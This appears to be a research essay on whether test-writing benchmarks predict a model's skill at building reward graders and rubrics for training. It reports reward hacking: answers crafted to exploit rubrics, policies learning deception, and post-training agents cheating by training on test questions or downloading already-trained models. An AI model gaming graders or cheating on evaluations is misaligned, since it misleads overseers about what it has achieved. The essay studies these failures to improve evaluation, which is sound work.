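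For a bug in Django, Astra's grader rejected any repair that changed a file named `__init__.py`, including the reference repair. Astra's own trial repair changed a different file, so the grader accepted it and Astra didn't notice the mistake. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The remedy is to vary the trial solutions in every way the task allows, which takes more thought than running more tests. In a separate set of runs, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its overall score by little more than a point.

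### Why scores might predict

Writing a test and building a grader both require reading a description, working out the correct behaviour and expressing it as a check. A model that often fails at this on SWT-Bench will probably also fail when it builds a grader.

The VerifierBench results suggest that SWT-Bench can catch the faults behind most false rejections, even though it runs tests on only one correct program. In records for nine models, 88 to 96% of false rejections came from graders that rejected every solution to a task, including the reference solution, and one correct program is enough to reveal that fault. In one set of 222 graders written by Astra, 123 accepted every valid solution, 76 accepted none and 23 accepted some. Only the last group could have a fault that a single correct program would miss. That group might be larger with a more varied set of solutions, because most of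 the valid variants in VerifierBench are cosmetic changes to the reference solution.

In several studies, training with stronger tests produced somewhat better policies, and Lu and colleagues got a much larger gain by repairing exploitable graders. In the RubricArmor study, Yang and colleagues found that an accuracy test that takes little compute ranked five rubric-writing methods in almost the same order as training did. If benchmark scores reflect the quality of a model's tests, and better tests produce better policies, the scores should predict training results.

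The prediction weakens at each step from benchmark scores to grader quality to training results. Suppose benchmark scores correlate at 0.6 with the quality of a model's graders, and that quality correlates at 0.6 with training results. If nothing else connects scores and results, they correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

General capability might make up for this, since stronger models tend to be better at both tasks. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having eleven models write rubrics for 150 questions that demand a definite answer the supplied evidence can't support. Claude Opus 5 then wrote answers designed to score well, and a rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. The exploitation rate was 8% for rubrics by Opus 5, 10–15% for most of the other strong models, and 26% for GPT-5.4-mini.

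Five of these models also appear in VerifierBench. The rank correlation between their resistance to exploitation and their VerifierBench scores is about 0.7. That is encouraging, but with five models the correlation would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two rankings were identical.

### Why they might not

Models seem to find deciding what counts as success the hardest part of building a grader. When agents in VerifierBench had to work out what state a system should end in, their graders accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions on average. TestGenEval and Eureka don't test this skill because they supply the definition of success, TestGenEval through the existing code and Eureka through the fitness function.

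Benchmarks with few wrong solutions also can't show how a rubric or test fails under attack. One question in *ImpossibleRubrics* asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. Claude Sonnet's rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of 0.0% and gave full marks on one criterion for that figure. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36. A handful of ordinary wrong answers might never have exposed the mistake.

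But resistance to attack is hard to measure. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacks and their scores unchanged, and varied only the set-up of the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest. The exploitation rate was 33% with one set-up and 76% with another. On the code tasks in VerifierBench, 17 of the 19 models accepted none of the attacks, but some did so by rejecting nearly everything, and the 17 models' overall scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

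A grader can also recognise bad work without being a good target for training. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested these two uses separately. They took answers to 105 medical questions and had a model edit each one, changing as little as possible, to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. They then scored the edited answers with a rubric written by experts, using

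Q = net number of expert criteria gained / number of expert criteria failed before the edit.

If an answer failed five expert criteria before the edit and four afterwards, Q is 0.2. Editing answers to meet rubrics written by the small model Qwen3.8-27B didn't improve their scores on the expert rubric, and editing them to meet Opus 5's rubrics improved those scores only slightly. Edits that made answers fail the model-written rubrics lowered the expert scores substantially. The usual ways of judging a rubric, such as its overlap with the experts' criteria, didn't reveal this difference. Skalnes and colleagues didn't train a policy, but training also pushes answers towards meeting a rubric's criteria.

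Results from training support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues' judges agreed closely with a stronger model before training, but they produced very different policies. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), further rounds of rubric generation didn't steadily improve the policies. The first round's criteria were broad and hard to verify, yet they gave the best results on GPQA and MMLU, two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

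Test writers also get more feedback than grader builders. They can learn within minutes whether a test runs, whereas the effect of one grader on a language model is usually too small to see. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the model being trained improves, so a benchmark that scores a grader once can't measure how well the model that wrote it would keep it up to date.

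These objections matter most when choosing between similar models. Almost any coding benchmark will show that a leading model should build better graders than a small, old one. It is much less clear whether a five-point lead on SWT-Bench predicts any difference in grader-building skill.

### Three statistical obstacles

A simple correlation between benchmark scores and training results could mislead because most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation among 17 benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

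Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component behind the scores and a much smaller second one that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and maths. Other researchers have found one factor or three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changes in which models were tested and to overly narrow sets of benchmarks.

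Suppose test writing and grader building each correlate at 0.8 with general capability and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If a study finds a correlation of 0.70, the part that general capability doesn't explain is

(0.70 − 0.64) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

The impressive figure of 0.70 would then be mostly evidence that some models are better than others at everything.

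Comparing only the best models reduces this problem but creates another, because their scores are close together. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that benchmarks covering models from a wide span of years tend to show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of scores among the top models divided by the spread among all of them, the expected correlation among the top models is

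ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With u = 0.4, a correlation of r = 0.7 falls to about 0.37. The drop is larger in VerifierBench, where the correlation between function-call and code tasks falls from 0.68 to −0.33 among only the eight models with the best function-call scores. With so few models, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but it gives no support for using one score to choose among the leaders.

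The harness adds noise to benchmark scores. Yin and colleagues ran seven models on the same tasks, both in Pi and in their developers' own harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 35.7 to 50.7. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.64. Differences in reasoning settings and ordinary variation between runs also contributed to the differences in scores.

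If two measures each correlate at only 0.64 with a repeat of themselves, a true correlation of 0.8 between them would appear as

0.8 × √(0.64 × 0.64) ≈ 0.51.

Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models, as Kusama and colleagues found with DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash.

### Benchmarks that cover more of the job

A benchmark in which agents run a whole training project might avoid some of these problems. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to raise a base model's score on a target benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions, which the models' developers had trained to follow instructions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for the base model Qwen3-4B, which starts at 4.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score to 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.8%, while the official version scores 44.8%.

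PostTrainBench measures the quality of the trained model, which the test-writing benchmarks don't. But an agent can do well by finding good examples for the model to imitate, without building a grader. The agent also receives the target benchmark and a way to run it, as *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) points out, so success is again defined in advance. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model someone else had already trained. A high score is therefore evidence of skill at training models, and only indirect evidence of skill at building graders.

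Some systems build whole environments, but they are production pipelines and don't rank models. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes one that designs coding tasks, writes their tests, looks for leaked answers, and reviews solutions to check the tests' verdicts. The pipeline keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. Like the K2 Team's loop, it covers most of the eight skills. Running the same pipeline with different models and comparing the resulting environments would turn it into a benchmark of grader building.

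AI developers may be best placed to make such comparisons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. A company that trains on thousands of graders could record which model wrote each one, how often people had to correct it and whether a policy later exploited it.

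### A study that would measure prediction

A direct study would start with 12 models and 200 tasks. Each model would write a grader for every task from the task description alone, using the same harness and budget. The researchers would also score each model on SWT-Bench, a test-suite benchmark, VerifierBench and an index of general capability.

They would then train copies of one policy, each on a different model's graders, with the same algorithm and settings. Two more sets of runs, one with graders that people had written and checked and one with random rewards, would show how much the choice of grader can matter. All the runs would need to be long enough for hacking to appear, since the deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment became common only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

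The main result would be each policy's success rate on hidden tests that people had checked. These tests should accept varied solutions, and the researchers should keep them hidden from every model in the study. A second result would be the gap between how often the policy passed the grader used to train it and how often it passed the hidden tests. A large gap would mean the policy had learned to exploit the grader. A low success rate with a small gap would point to false rejections or overly hard tasks.

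Each set of graders would need at least three training runs. For one of Chambon and colleagues' policies, the 95% margin on a single run was 1.4 points, and averaging three runs would reduce it to about 0.8. If the 12 policies covered a range of six points, neighbours in the ranking would be only about half a point apart on average, and much of the order would be uncertain even with three runs each.

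Three runs for each of the 12 models make 36. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task, which Barber and Denain cite, these would cost

200 × $2,400 × 36 ≈ $17 million.

A small policy would cost far less, but the result might not apply to a stronger one that finds more exploits.

With 12 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. Even then, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.87. If the true correlation were 0.6, the study would have about an even chance of detecting it. The researchers would also have to test whether SWT-Bench scores improve the prediction after controlling for general capability, as Gevers and Daelemans did for commonsense benchmarks. Twelve models are too few to do that reliably.

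With 30 models, the correlation needed for statistical significance falls to 0.36, and the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 rises to over 90%. But there may not be 30 models of similar ability, and adding old or small ones would again let differences in general capability dominate the result. Researchers could instead train several versions of one model that differ mainly in how much they have practiced writing tests, then compare the graders those versions build. This would directly test whether getting better at writing tests makes a model better at building graders.
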